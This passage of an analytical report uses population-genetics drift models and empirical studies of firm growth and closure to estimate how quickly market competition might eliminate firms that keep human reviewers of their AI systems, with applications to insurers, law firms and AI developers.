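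Noise therefore slows selection only if the closure rate stays fixed, and it may not. Suppose firms close when their margin falls 20 points below the average for firms without reviewers, however many firms that is. With a σx of 5 points, almost no firms close and s is practically zero. At 10 points, about 2 percent of firms without reviewers close each year and s is 0.55 percent. At 20 points, 16 percent close and s is 1.4 percent. More noise speeds up selection in this range because, without bad luck, no firm would be close enough to failure for the cost of reviewers to matter. Beyond about 25 points the effect reverses, and s is down to 1.3 percent at 40.

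### When luck lasts

A firm can also be lucky once and benefit for decades. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models this possibility. Its basic simulation has 50 firms, each with an equal chance of having high skill, worth 1 unit of performance, or low skill, worth 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck. In each period the worst-performing 10 percent drop out, and new firms replace them, each with the same even chance of high skill. Here, a high-skill firm corresponds to one that saves the cost of reviewers.

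Denrell and colleagues prove that if each firm draws new luck every period, the proportion of high-skill firms always rises, for any continuous distribution of luck. Their proof assumes a very large population where failed firms are not replaced. If each firm instead draws its luck once and keeps it, the result depends on the shape of the distribution. The proportion of high-skill firms still rises when luck is normally distributed. When the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, the proportion rises at first and then falls back toward 50 percent. Firms that had survived 100 periods were then less likely to have high skill than firms that had survived 20.

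Survivors of many rounds must have passed a very high threshold, and how much we can infer about their skill depends on how people usually pass such thresholds. The following figures come from applying the simulation's two distributions, a normal distribution and a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, to a population that is half high-skill.

| Performance needed to survive | High-skill firms among survivors, normal luck | High-skill firms among survivors, long-tailed luck |
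|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

If luck is normally distributed, a firm has almost no chance of reaching a performance of 10 without skill and only a small chance with it, so one extra unit of skill greatly improves its odds. If luck is long-tailed, a firm lucky enough to reach 10 would probably have reached 11 as well. One unit of skill then hardly affects its chances, and the survivors are close to a random sample of skilled and unskilled firms.

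This explains the return to 50 percent, but not why skilled firms would ever fail *more* often than unskilled ones. Early rounds remove most of the unskilled firms that had ordinary luck. The unskilled firms that remain had exceptional luck and are far above the bar. Many skilled firms survived the early rounds with only middling luck because their skill made up for it, so they are closer to the bar and fail next as it rises.

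Harsher selection has the same effect as longer selection, because removing a larger fraction of firms also raises the performance a firm needs to survive. Denrell and colleagues use this to question the assumption that firms that survived fiercer competition must be better. More intense competition therefore doesn't necessarily remove a costly practice such as human oversight more thoroughly. Past some point, additional pressure mainly selects for whatever produced the extreme successes, which might have had nothing to do with reviewers.

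The result holds only if luck has a longer tail than skill, luck persists, and survival depends on beating other firms. If firms only have to clear a fixed bar, the proportion of high-skill firms doesn't decline. The persistence need not be complete, but it must be high. In simulations where the worst 35 percent of firms left each period, skill eventually declined if firms carried over more than 90 percent of their previous performance, but only leveled off at 80 percent.

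The result doesn't depend on firms closing. In another simulation all 50 firms survived, and each period those that performed above the market average grew by 10 percent while those below it shrank by 10 percent. Under long-tailed luck, the share-weighted average of skill again rose and then fell, as the luckiest firm's market share approached 100 percent.

It is uncertain how often real firms meet these conditions. Denrell and colleagues cite evidence that growth in one year only weakly predicts growth in the next, and that growth rates have moderately heavy tails. With such tails, their theorem predicts that skill stops spreading but does not decline. They consider the full effect more likely where success builds on itself, as with products that become more useful as more people use them. An early hit can then give a company a lead that it keeps for years.

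Their skill advantage is also much larger, relative to luck, than the saving from dropping oversight. One unit of skill equals one standard deviation of normally distributed luck, whereas the saving in the standing example is a thirtieth of one. If 50 firms each drew their luck once from a normal distribution, and the best performer eventually took the whole market, the winner would be a firm without reviewers only about 52 percent of the time. Even normally distributed luck can therefore outweigh a small cost if the luck is permanent and one firm takes everything.

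### Which markets resemble which case

When firms expand by reinvesting their earnings, as in Winter's account, growth rises roughly linearly with performance. An extra point of margin funds about the same amount of expansion in a good year as in a bad one. Gradual movement of customers toward firms with lower prices could work similarly. In these markets, noise does not slow the erosion of oversight.

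Noise slows selection where firms compete for a fixed number of places, as when an investor funds the best ten of a hundred start-ups, a hospital group drops its worst-rated suppliers every year, or a customer takes the lower of two insurers' quotes. Suppose one insurer has human reviewers and quotes 1 percent more on average. If quotes never varied for other reasons, it would lose every time. If each insurer's quotes vary independently by 5 percent, it wins 44 percent of the time, and if they vary by 10 percent, it wins 47 percent.

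Bankruptcy is harder to classify. It resembles the fixed bar because a firm fails when it can't pay its debts, whatever its rank. But the bar moves if competitors cut prices, and a recession can push half an industry toward it at once. Noise could speed or slow selection in this case, and more volatility is most likely to hasten the loss of oversight in an industry where failures are currently rare.

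Oversight may also change how much a firm's fortunes vary, which the assumption of equal noise for every firm rules out. Denrell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a practice with the best average results can lose out if its results are also the most variable. Reviewers who catch an AI system's worst mistakes might lower a firm's average margin slightly while preventing some of its disasters. In the market where 10 percent of firms without reviewers close each year, those firms' margins have a standard deviation of 10 points. If reviewers cost 1 point of margin but reduced the standard deviation to 9, only 9.5 percent of firms with reviewers would close, and selection would favor oversight despite its cost. With a reduction to about 9.2, firms with and without reviewers would close at the same rate.

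All these effects of noise change how k, the amount oversight takes out of a firm's margin, converts to s, the amount it takes out of the firm's growth. Converting a cost estimate to s therefore requires knowing which kind of market the firm is in. A direct measurement of s, which compares the growth of firms with and without reviewers and counts closures as a growth factor of zero, already includes the effects of the cutoffs and noise during that period. The standing example sets s directly at 1 point of growth, so its 30 points of luck give no reason to expect the decline from 50 to 10 percent to take longer than 219 years.

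## When does chance outweigh the cost of oversight?

The 219 years in the standing example is an average over all possible chance outcomes, but a real market runs only once. In a market of five equal insurers, one firm's unusually good year can move the oversight share by about 3 points, more than a one-point growth handicap moves it in a decade. In a market of a thousand equal insurers, the same good year moves it by about 0.015 points.

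Population geneticists developed a way to compare selection with drift in genes, and with one change of units it works for firms too.

### What the nearly neutral theory claimed for genes

In the 1960s, biologists began measuring how much proteins vary within a species, and found more variation than selection could easily explain. *Molecular Population Genetics*, a review, recounts that selection could have preserved all those variants, or driven all the replacements of one variant by another, only if an implausible number of individuals had died or failed to reproduce. Kimura proposed instead that most variants make no difference to fitness, so their frequencies drift by chance until each variant either disappears or spreads through the whole population (*fixation*).

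Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in 1973 to slightly harmful mutations. Selection reliably removes such mutations from large populations, but in small ones they can spread by chance. Small populations should therefore accumulate more of them than large ones.

Geneticists measure drift against an idealized population of fixed size N, in which every member of a new generation copies its gene from a randomly chosen member of the last one. If a share p of the population has the gene, p changes in one generation by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/N. A real population's *effective population size*, Ne, is the size of the idealized population that would drift as much. Ne is usually smaller than the real population's number of individuals.

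Drift takes very roughly Ne generations to fix or eliminate a gene. In that time, selection would change the gene's share by about Ne × s × p(1 − p). If Ne × s is far below 1, drift has usually fixed or eliminated the gene before selection has changed its share very much. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives the usual working ranges. Selection determines the outcome when Ne × s is far above 10, the gene is effectively neutral when Ne × s is far below 1, and both forces matter in between.

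The exact boundary is a convention. The essay *Fruit of Preterition*, which applies the theory of selection to AI, puts it at Ne × s = 1. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) put it at one half in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, but nothing changes abruptly at either value.

### The effective population size of a market

The following conversion to firms is an illustration, not an established result. It assumes that luck is independent across firms and years, that firms with oversight are no larger or smaller than the rest, and that market concentration stays constant.

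Take a firm with market share q whose growth is ε above expectation this year. If the firm keeps oversight, the oversight share rises by about q × ε × (1 − p). If it doesn't, the oversight share falls by about q × ε × p. Both cases fit one expression, where z is again 1 with oversight and 0 without:

effect of one firm's luck on p ≈ q × ε × (z − p)

The variances of independent effects add up. Since ε has variance σ², the variance of the year's change in p is σ² times the sum of q² × (z − p)² over all firms. If oversight is unrelated to size, this sum is about p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared market shares. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index, H, and use it to measure concentration. It equals 1/n for n equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. So

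variance of one year's change in p ≈ σ² × H × p(1 − p)

Setting this equal to the geneticists' p(1 − p)/Ne gives

Ne ≈ 1/(σ² × H)

Five equal firms have an H of 0.2. With a σ of 0.3, their effective population size (Ne) is 1/(0.09 × 0.2), or about 56. In biology, Ne is usually smaller than the head count, but here it is larger because firms' yearly fortunes vary much less than organisms' reproduction does. The number of copies an individual leaves in the idealized population has a variance of about 1, while a firm's growth factor in the standing example has a variance of 0.09, so each firm adds about as much to Ne as eleven organisms would.

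The number of individuals isn't enough to determine the strength of drift, even in standard genetic models. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) covers models that replace anything from one individual to the whole population at each step. Over that range, a single favorable mutant's chance of fixation in a large population rises from about s to about 2s. The formula for firms accounts for such differences by matching the variance.

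### Ten years in a small market and a large one

Selection lowers the oversight share by about 2.5 points over ten years, regardless of the number of firms. Chance makes the actual change vary around this figure. With 1,000 equal firms, the standard deviation of the yearly change is the square root of 0.09 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.47 points. When yearly changes are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of time, so it reaches about 1.5 points after ten years. With five firms, it reaches about 21 points.

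| Equal firms | Ne | Ne × s | Standard deviation after ten years | Chance that oversight eventually takes the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 0.56 | 21 points | 36% |
| 9 | 100 | 1.0 | 16 points | 27% |
| 20 | 222 | 2.2 | 11 points | 10% |
| 100 | 1,111 | 11 | 4.7 points | about 1 in 67,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,111 | 111 | 1.5 points | practically nil |

In the five-firm market, the oversight share has about a 45 percent chance of being higher after ten years than at the start, despite the cost. With 1,000 firms, that chance is about 5 percent.

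The number of firms needed for selection to dominate depends on the time horizon. A market needs about 360 equal firms for the expected effect of selection over ten years to match even one standard deviation of drift. But selection accumulates in proportion to time and drift only with its square root, so selection's effect grows relative to drift over the decades, and nine firms are enough for Ne × s to reach 1. A market of 100 firms could therefore look random for a decade even though oversight was almost certain to lose eventually.

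### The chance that oversight takes the whole market

The last column of the table comes from a formula of Kimura's. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treats a gene's frequency as a quantity that moves continuously, with a known average change and variance per generation, and solves for the probability that it ends at 100 percent rather than zero. His version is for organisms that carry two copies of each gene. Joshi and colleagues give the version for organisms with one copy, which is closer to a firm with one oversight practice. For a trait that costs s, it becomes

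u = (1 − exp(2 Ne s p)) / (1 − exp(2 Ne s))

where u is the probability that oversight takes the whole market. When p is one half, this simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(Ne s)). With five firms, Ne × s is 0.56 and u is 36 percent. If oversight were free, u would be 50 percent. A one-point growth handicap, kept up forever, therefore takes away only 14 points of oversight's chances.

Kimura notes a result by the geneticist Alan Robertson that explains this limit. Selection can act only until one side wins. When Ne × s is small, the total change it is expected to make by then is the first generation's change multiplied by the effective population size, or by 2N for genes in two copies. In the five-firm market, the first year's change is −0.25 points, so the expected total is 56 times that, or −14 points.

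With five firms, oversight still has a 64 percent chance of disappearing, and most of that risk would remain even if reviewers cost nothing. Drift can also be faster than selection. The standard formula for a neutral gene that starts at one half gives an average of about 1.4 × Ne generations until one variant replaces the other, which for Ne = 56 is 77 years. Selection alone would take 219 years just to reduce the share to 10 percent.

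Dividing a market into smaller ones can also preserve oversight. Suppose a country has a thousand towns, each with five equal law firms that never take clients from another town. Each town drifts separately, and oversight eventually takes over in about 36 percent of them, which is also where the national oversight share would settle. A single national market of 5,000 firms would have lost oversight almost completely. Firms that expanded from one town to another would gradually undo this protection.

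Chance can also work against firms that drop oversight, even in a huge market. Suppose all 1,000 firms have reviewers and one dismisses them. If no other firm ever copies it, the formula gives its practice about a 20 percent chance of taking over the market. The other 80 percent of the time, the firm shrinks away through bad luck before its small advantage can matter. If twenty firms dismiss their reviewers at the start, the chance of takeover is about 99 percent. Chance is most likely to eliminate a practice while few firms have it, so in a large market oversight is much more likely to survive when one firm drops it than when a group does.

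### How rough these numbers are for five firms

Kimura assumed a population large enough, and changes per generation small enough, for the share to move almost smoothly, which is a poor fit for five firms. If the firms are equal in size, they can't start from an even split. The closest they can get is two or three firms with oversight. The formula gives oversight a 27 percent chance with two and a 47 percent chance with three, so one manager's decision at the start changes that chance more than the whole future cost of oversight does.

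The answer is also very sensitive to σ, because Ne depends on its square. A market with few firms is nearly neutral only if their growth varies a lot, and a big insurer with millions of customers may have steadier growth than a small one. If the five firms' growth varied by 10 points rather than 30, Ne would be 500 and oversight's chance of winning would be 0.7 percent.

Constant concentration is a doubtful assumption too, because the luck that causes drift also makes firms unequal. With a σ of 0.3, H rises by about 9 percent a year in a market of many initially equal firms, unless something such as start-ups or the breakup of large firms holds it down. After ten years, 1,000 firms that started equal would have an H of about 0.0024 instead of 0.001, and the standard deviation of the oversight share would be about 1.8 points instead of 1.5. The difference is small over a decade, but over a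 century a few firms could come to dominate the market.

Concentration might also depend on oversight itself. Joshi and colleagues study genes that change the size of the population as they spread, for example by releasing nutrients that every member can use. The chance of fixation stays close to the classical values in very small and very large populations. It can differ substantially in populations between these extremes, and depends most on how the population responds while the new gene is still rare. If the first insurers to drop reviewers started a price war that pushed small rivals to merge, Ne would fall just when the new practice was most exposed to chance, an effect the formula cannot include.

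The assumption that oversight is unrelated to firm size doesn't matter at an even split, where the variance is the same whichever firms have reviewers. Later, it can make the formula badly wrong. If one large firm with 10 percent of the market has all the remaining oversight, and hundreds of tiny firms share the other 90 percent, the variance is about nine times what the formula gives, because the future of oversight depends on one company's luck.

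Firms may also have lasting advantages unrelated to oversight, so a firm's good years may not be independent of each other. If firms' permanent growth rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, then after about 36 years these differences would have spread firms' sizes apart as much as yearly luck had. Oversight would become more or less common depending on its adopters' other advantages.

A similar problem arises in species that reproduce asexually, because each gene stays attached to all the others. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* tested whether species with larger effective populations remove slightly harmful mutations more efficiently. It found no significant relationship across all the species until it accounted for how each one reproduces, and asexual species showed signs of weaker selection. A firm passes on its practices as a bundle,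 which is closer to asexual reproduction, so population size alone may be an even worse guide to how efficiently selection works among firms than among most species.

The exact values of the tiny probabilities at the other end of the table mean little. *Taming the diffusion approximation through a controlling-factor WKB method* (2020) includes a case in which a harmful mutation has a very small chance of fixation and the smooth approximation doesn't match the correct curve. But the qualitative result for 1,000 firms doesn't need that precision, because chance would have to keep favoring oversight across hundreds of firms for centuries.

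### Shocks that hit every firm of one type

All the calculations so far let good and bad luck average out across firms, but luck that hits every firm of one type at once doesn't average out. Suppose every unsupervised insurer uses the same AI model, and the model starts rejecting valid claims. If those insurers shrink by 20 percent in a year while insurers with reviewers hold steady, the oversight share rises from 50 to 55.6 percent. That undoes about 22 years of selection, whether the market has five insurers or five thousand.

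Shared shocks can also reduce the oversight share, such as a sudden rise in reviewers' wages or a better model that lets every unsupervised firm cut its prices at once. But a recession that hits both types of firm equally leaves the share unchanged, because it depends only on the difference in growth between them.

Kimura's 1962 paper includes this kind of luck by letting the selection coefficient itself vary at random from one generation to the next. For firms, if V is the variance of the shared difference in growth between the two types, the variance of a year's change in p becomes

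σ² × H × p(1 − p) + V × p²(1 − p)²

The first term shrinks as the number of firms grows, but the second doesn't contain H, so it stays the same. If shared shocks have a standard deviation of 5 points a year, V is 0.0025. Starting from an even split, these shocks alone give the oversight share a standard deviation of about 4 points after ten years. That is more than the 2.5 points lost to selection, and more than twice the standard deviation due to independent luck in a market of 1,000 firms.

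Shocks of this size would still average out over longer periods. Kimura found that a gene that is advantageous on average has a real chance of losing in an extremely large population only if V exceeds twice its average advantage. In the standing example, the advantage of dropping oversight is 0.01, so V would have to exceed 0.02, which means shared shocks of more than about 14 points a year. With shocks of 20 points, Kimura's formula gives oversight about an 18 percent chance of taking over nearly the whole market, even with infinitely many firms.

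Those are very large shocks to recur every year. A single rare disaster is easier to imagine, and *Fruit of Preterition* gives a stylized example. A tribe can live in gardens, where its population multiplies tenfold in 99 generations out of 100 but dies out in the remaining one, or on a heath, where it always grows by 10 percent. Tribes in the gardens do far better for about a hundred generations, and then one disaster kills them all. If the disaster had struck each family separately, the gardens would have lost 1 percent of their families per generation and kept thriving. Similarly, a group of firms can easily absorb a rare AI failure that strikes them one at a time, but a failure that strikes them together can reverse the direction of market selection.

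### AI developers and the firms that use their models

Markets for AI models are much closer to the five-firm case than to the thousand-firm one. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", though it notes that market share data are hard to obtain. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five developers it believes had the most computing capacity in 2025–2026.

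Their sales are less evenly spread than that list might suggest. In *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. These shares give an H of about 0.41, the same as a market of two and a half equal firms.

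Revenue figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). If these two were the whole market, H would be about 0.53. The comparison probably overstates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own cut (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026).

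With an H of 0.41 and the standing example's other numbers, Ne is about 27 and Ne × s is 0.27. Starting from half the market, a practice that slowed a developer's growth by one point a year would have about a 43 percent chance of taking over. This may still overstate the role of selection, because these firms' growth varies by much more than 30 points. Menlo Ventures estimates that in one year Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9. Relative to the market, Anthropic grew by 38 percent while Google shrank by 57 percent. If σ were 50 points, Ne would be about 10 and the practice's chance of taking over about 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from chance alone.

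The OECD also finds that technological leadership changes hands often, and that models stay among the best for their price for only a few months. The number of developers with a model in that group has risen from two to eight in three years. More competitors would raise Ne if they took substantial sales from the leaders, but frequent changes of leadership raise σ, which lowers Ne. Whether a leading developer keeps people reviewing its AI systems' work may therefore depend much more on which company releases the best model next than on what the reviewers cost.

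Law is a plausible contrast, because it has many firms and already uses AI. Menlo Ventures mentions two applications, Harvey and Legora, that have rebuilt their contract review around AI agents. H can never exceed the largest firm's market share, so a rough calculation doesn't require every firm's share. Suppose, for illustration, that no law firm collects more than 1 percent of a country's legal fees. H is then at most 0.01, Ne is at least 1,111, and Ne × s is at least 11. Oversight with the same one-point cost would be nearly neutral among AI developers but would almost certainly lose out among these law firms, though this would still take centuries through growth differences alone.

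But the law firms buy their AI from the concentrated market. Suppose unsupervised law firms split their spending among developers in the proportions that Menlo Ventures reports, and each developer's successes and failures move its unsupervised customers' growth by 10 points a year, independently of the other developers. The shared shock to unsupervised firms would have a standard deviation of 10 points times the square root of 0.41, or 6.4 points. Over ten years, these shocks would move the oversight share by about 5 points in either direction, twice the expected effect of selection, even with a million law firms.

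## How strongly do real markets favour more productive firms?

An insurer's accounts can show what its reviewers cost, but not how much growth it loses because of them. To get from the cost of oversight, k, to the selection coefficient, s, we need the *growth response*: the percentage points of yearly growth a firm loses for each 1 percent by which its productivity falls short of its rivals'. Then

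s = growth response × k

Suppose an insurer needs a dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly sales and reinvests all its profit. Each percentage point of margin it spends on reviewers then lowers its growth by one point, so its growth response is 1. If the owners take half the profit as dividends, the response is 0.5. Economists find much smaller responses in real markets, mostly below 0.1.

Most of their studies use labor productivity, which is value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of everything it buys except labor. If an insurer with 100 employees hires one reviewer and sells no more insurance as a result, its value added per worker falls by about 1 percent. In this section, a k of 1 percent means a drop of that size. The standing example instead sets s directly at 1 point of growth.

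### Manufacturers in four countries

The broadest comparison is *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), which covers 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly from 2000 to 2007. The American firms were all listed on a stock exchange.

The standard deviation of yearly sales growth within an average industry was 20 percent in France, 28 percent in Germany, 29 percent in the US and 40 percent in the UK, so the standing example's 30 points is realistic. Productivity varied even more. A British firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below. Firms evidently coexist for years with productivity gaps much larger than a 1 percent cost.

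Dosi and colleagues split each industry's productivity growth into changes within firms and reallocation between them, much as the Price equation separates transmission from selection. In the median industry, reallocation supplied 10 percent of productivity growth in France, −1 percent in Germany, 6 percent in the UK and 9 percent in the US. The negative figure means that employment shifted slightly toward less productive firms. Individual industries varied a lot, with no consistent pattern. In computers and electronics, reallocation supplied 51 percent of productivity growth in the UK and −3 percent in Germany.

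These shares imply a rough growth response. By the Price equation, reallocation raises an industry's average productivity by the covariance of growth and productivity, which is the growth response times the variance of productivity. The standard deviation of (log) productivity was about 0.5, so its variance was about 0.25. If reallocation supplies a tenth of an assumed 3 percent annual rise in productivity, the growth response is 0.003/0.25, or 0.012. A firm that gave up 1 percent of its productivity for oversight would then grow about 0.01 percentage points a year more slowly.

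Dosi and colleagues consider this kind of decomposition too indirect, so they also regressed firms' growth on their productivity. With productivity in logarithms, the typical result was

growth this year ≈ 0.2 × productivity this year − 0.2 × productivity last year

plus terms for the year, the firm's average productivity and its other lasting characteristics. On average across industries, the productivity terms together accounted for 19 percent of the variance in growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 14 percent in the UK and 15 percent in the US. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Its level accounted for between 0 and 3 percent.

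The speed of selection depends on the coefficients, so these percentages are a poor guide to it, like the R² in the standing example. But the paper treats them as evidence that selection is weak.

### One loss, or a loss every year

Suppose an insurer hires reviewers and its productivity falls permanently by 1 percent. In the first year, its growth is 0.2 points lower. In the second year, its lower current productivity again lowers growth by 0.2 points, but the negative coefficient on the previous year's productivity adds 0.2 points back. From then on the insurer grows as fast as its rivals but stays 0.2 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If firms with half the market all did this in the same year, the oversight share would fall from 50 to 49.95 percent and stay there.

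We would see this if productivity determined a firm's size rather than its growth rate. If log sales equal 0.2 times log productivity plus a constant, then the yearly change in log sales is 0.2 times the *change* in log productivity. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) describes both kinds of model. In rational equilibrium models, a firm needs a minimum productivity to stay in the market, and above that minimum its productivity determines its size. In evolutionary models, a more productive firm keeps gaining market share. The formula −s p(1 − p), with a constant s, belongs to the evolutionary kind. If the equilibrium models are closer to the truth, a fixed cost of oversight can't keep reducing the oversight share year after year, except by pushing firms below the minimum.

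Market selection could erode human oversight faster if the productivity lost by keeping it grew over time. If unsupervised AI systems improved so fast that keeping human reviewers put a firm another 1 percent behind its rivals in productivity every year, its growth rate would fall by another 0.2 percentage points each year. After a decade, the firm would be about 10 percent less productive than its rivals.

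But the 0.2 may have little to do with competition over costs. A manufacturer that wins a big order sells more with the same staff, so its sales and its value added per worker rise together. When the order ends the next year, sales fall after a year of high productivity. Enough such orders would produce a positive coefficient on this year's productivity and a negative one on last year's, even if costs had no effect on customers' choices. Dosi and colleagues accept that reverse causality and missing variables probably inflate their estimates. They tested whether past growth predicts productivity and concluded that it doesn't, but that test can't detect effects within a single year.

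The results with their alternative measure, total factor productivity, strengthen this suspicion. Total factor productivity is the part of a firm's sales that its workers and capital don't explain, so an unexpected order raises it almost automatically. With this measure, the coefficient on current productivity in the median industry is higher, ranging from about 0.3 in the US to 1.3 in France. The coefficient on last year's productivity is again about the same size, with the opposite sign.

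If temporary orders explain much of the 0.2, it is weak evidence about the effect of a permanent cost. Lasting differences between firms are better evidence. Dosi and colleagues also related firms' average growth in 2004–2007 to their average productivity in that period and in the one before. A firm that is permanently 1 percent less productive lags in both periods, so the sum of the two coefficients gives its yearly loss of growth. In the median industry, this sum is about 0.04 in France, 0.01 in Germany and 0.05 in the UK and the US. The same sum in the yearly regressions has a median of about 0.02 in all four countries.

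So a permanent cost probably reduces growth every year, but by very little. At 0.02 points a year, the losses would take ten years to add up to the single loss of 0.2 percent.

Dosi and colleagues suspect that their industry categories are too broad. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. Productivity might matter a great deal within each segment and still show no relation to growth across the car industry. The two insurers that opened this report sell the same policies to the same people, so selection between them might be stronger than the industry-wide results suggest. But the yearly regressions already compare each firm with its own average, and a firm presumably stays in the same segment from one year to the next, so broad categories explain those results less well than they explain the long-run averages.

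### Productive firms earn more without growing much faster

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, used narrower industries so that the firms in each were more likely to be competitors. They studied French and Italian firms with at least 20 employees for up to sixteen years. More productive firms had persistently higher profits, but neither productivity nor profitability had much relation to growth. According to Dosi and colleagues, productivity explained only 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth in that study. They attribute the low figure partly to its method, which counts a firm's lasting productivity advantage among the unexplained differences between firms.

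If oversight works like other costs, it would mainly reduce profits. The insurer with reviewers would earn its owners a little less, but it could keep the reviewers for a long time without losing many customers.

Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, argue that weak correlations like these can hide real selection. A fast-growing firm may have to raise wages to attract enough staff, and the higher costs make it look less competitive. They recommend measuring several characteristics at once to separate each one's direct effect on growth, which biologists call the *selection gradient*, from its overall association with growth. The gradient would be a better basis for s because it can leave out influences such as a slow-growing hospital market.

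*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found little relation between the level of productivity and growth among young American firms, which might be expected to face harsher selection than established ones. Its growth analysis used 863 independent firms, in services as well as manufacturing, from a survey that followed firms founded in 2004 until 2011. The coefficients were 0.39 for current productivity and −0.36 for the previous year's. Both were larger in size than among the manufacturers, but they still nearly canceled. The level of productivity had a coefficient of 0.029 in comparisons between firms, which is only weakly significant, and −0.016 in comparisons of each firm with its own average, which can't be distinguished from zero.

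Profit margins explained only about 1.4 percent of the variance in growth, while productivity explained 19 to 21 percent. Of the thirteen earlier studies of profit and growth that the paper lists, six found no clear relationship and one found a negative one. So a firm that gives up a point of margin won't necessarily grow noticeably more slowly, contrary to what Winter's account assumes.

The relationship between productivity and growth may not be a straight line. Using Canadian tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that the growth of firms' fixed assets first rises with labor productivity and then falls. On the falling side, slightly lower productivity would go with faster growth. But the curve covers only fixed assets, and a firm can gain customers without buying many machines. It is also only an association, so it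 doesn't mean that a highly productive firm could grow faster by hiring reviewers it doesn't need.

### Closures

When a firm disappears from the four-country study's data, the researchers can't tell whether it closed or just stopped reporting. If productivity affected survival more than growth, the study would miss most of the selection.

The survey of new American firms does record closures. On average, about 6.5 percent of the firms closed each year.

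| Labor productivity | Firms closing in a year |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.1% |
| Second fifth | 7.0% |
| Middle fifth | 6.6% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.5% |
| Highest fifth | 4.3% |

A firm's risk of closing depends on its level of productivity, not on changes in that level. Dosi and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.158 on the level, which means that a firm with 1 percent lower productivity has about a 0.16 percent higher risk of closing. This increase is relative, so a yearly risk of 6.5 percent would rise to 6.51 percent, and closures add about 0.01 points to s. Together with the 0.029 from growth, s comes to about 0.04 points. This calculation weights all closures equally, but the firms that close are probably smaller than average, which would make the effect on market shares smaller.

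Closures in this survey are also far from the sharp productivity cutoff that makes selection efficient. If only the least productive 6.5 percent of firms closed each year, all closures would come from the least productive fifth. That fifth accounted for 36 percent of closures, and the most productive fifth accounted for 13 percent. If closures were random, each fifth would have accounted for 20 percent. Productivity explained only about 6 percent of the variation in which firms closed, while the state where a firm was located explained about three times as much.

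### The case for stronger selection

All these estimates could be too low, because none of the studies measures productivity very well. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. They found that efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, so a measure based on revenue makes them look less efficient than they are. They conclude that earlier work understated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival.

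Dosi and colleagues adjust sales for average industry prices, so a firm's own prices still affect their measure of productivity. If half the variation in measured productivity came from prices and errors unrelated to growth, the true growth response would be about twice the measured one, or 0.1 instead of 0.05 for the UK and the US. Prices could also hide the cost of oversight. An insurer that pays reviewers and charges customers extra for their work might have the same revenue per worker as a rival without reviewers.

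American census records give more reason to think that selection works. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) combined about two million yearly observations of manufacturing plants with data on firms across the private nonfarm economy. More productive businesses grew faster and survived more often. But this response to productivity weakened after 2000, even though productivity differences between businesses widened. For young high-tech firms, it fell to about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two thirds of its peak in the economy as a whole. Decker and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that hiring and firing became more costly.

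Decker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 this decline was reducing yearly productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 percentage points. With the same variance of 0.25 as before, this implies that the growth response fell by roughly 0.02/0.25, or 0.08. If it fell by half, it went from about 0.16 at its peak to 0.08. A narrower spread of productivity would make both figures higher. But the 2 points are an upper estimate, and in their 2020 article they call the evidence for a drag on overall productivity only suggestive.

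Selection, or something close to it, changed the entire American retail sector. Decker and colleagues cite research showing that single-store firms fell from half of retail sales and employment to a third between 1977 and 2007. National chains were about 30 percent more productive on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of single-store firms' share to other firms' share halved over those thirty years, a decline of about 2.3 percent a year. Dividing that rate by the 30 percent productivity gap gives a growth response of about 0.08.

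The growth response in the strict sense was probably lower than that figure, which is calculated as if productivity explained the whole shift. The chains also had famous names, wide selections and bargaining power over suppliers, and part of the shift came from new chains and from single stores that opened a second branch. Even with a 30 percent cost disadvantage, small retailers took three decades to fall from half the market to a third.

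Evidence from a much narrower market also supports the idea that selection is hard to see in data on broad industries. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri describe a 2012 study of compact cars in Germany by Cantner and colleagues, which scored each model on its price and four main characteristics. Models with better scores gained market share, as evolutionary theory predicts. But the scores combine price with quality, so the result doesn't show how much a small cost would matter by itself. A review step that made a product more reliable might even improve its score.

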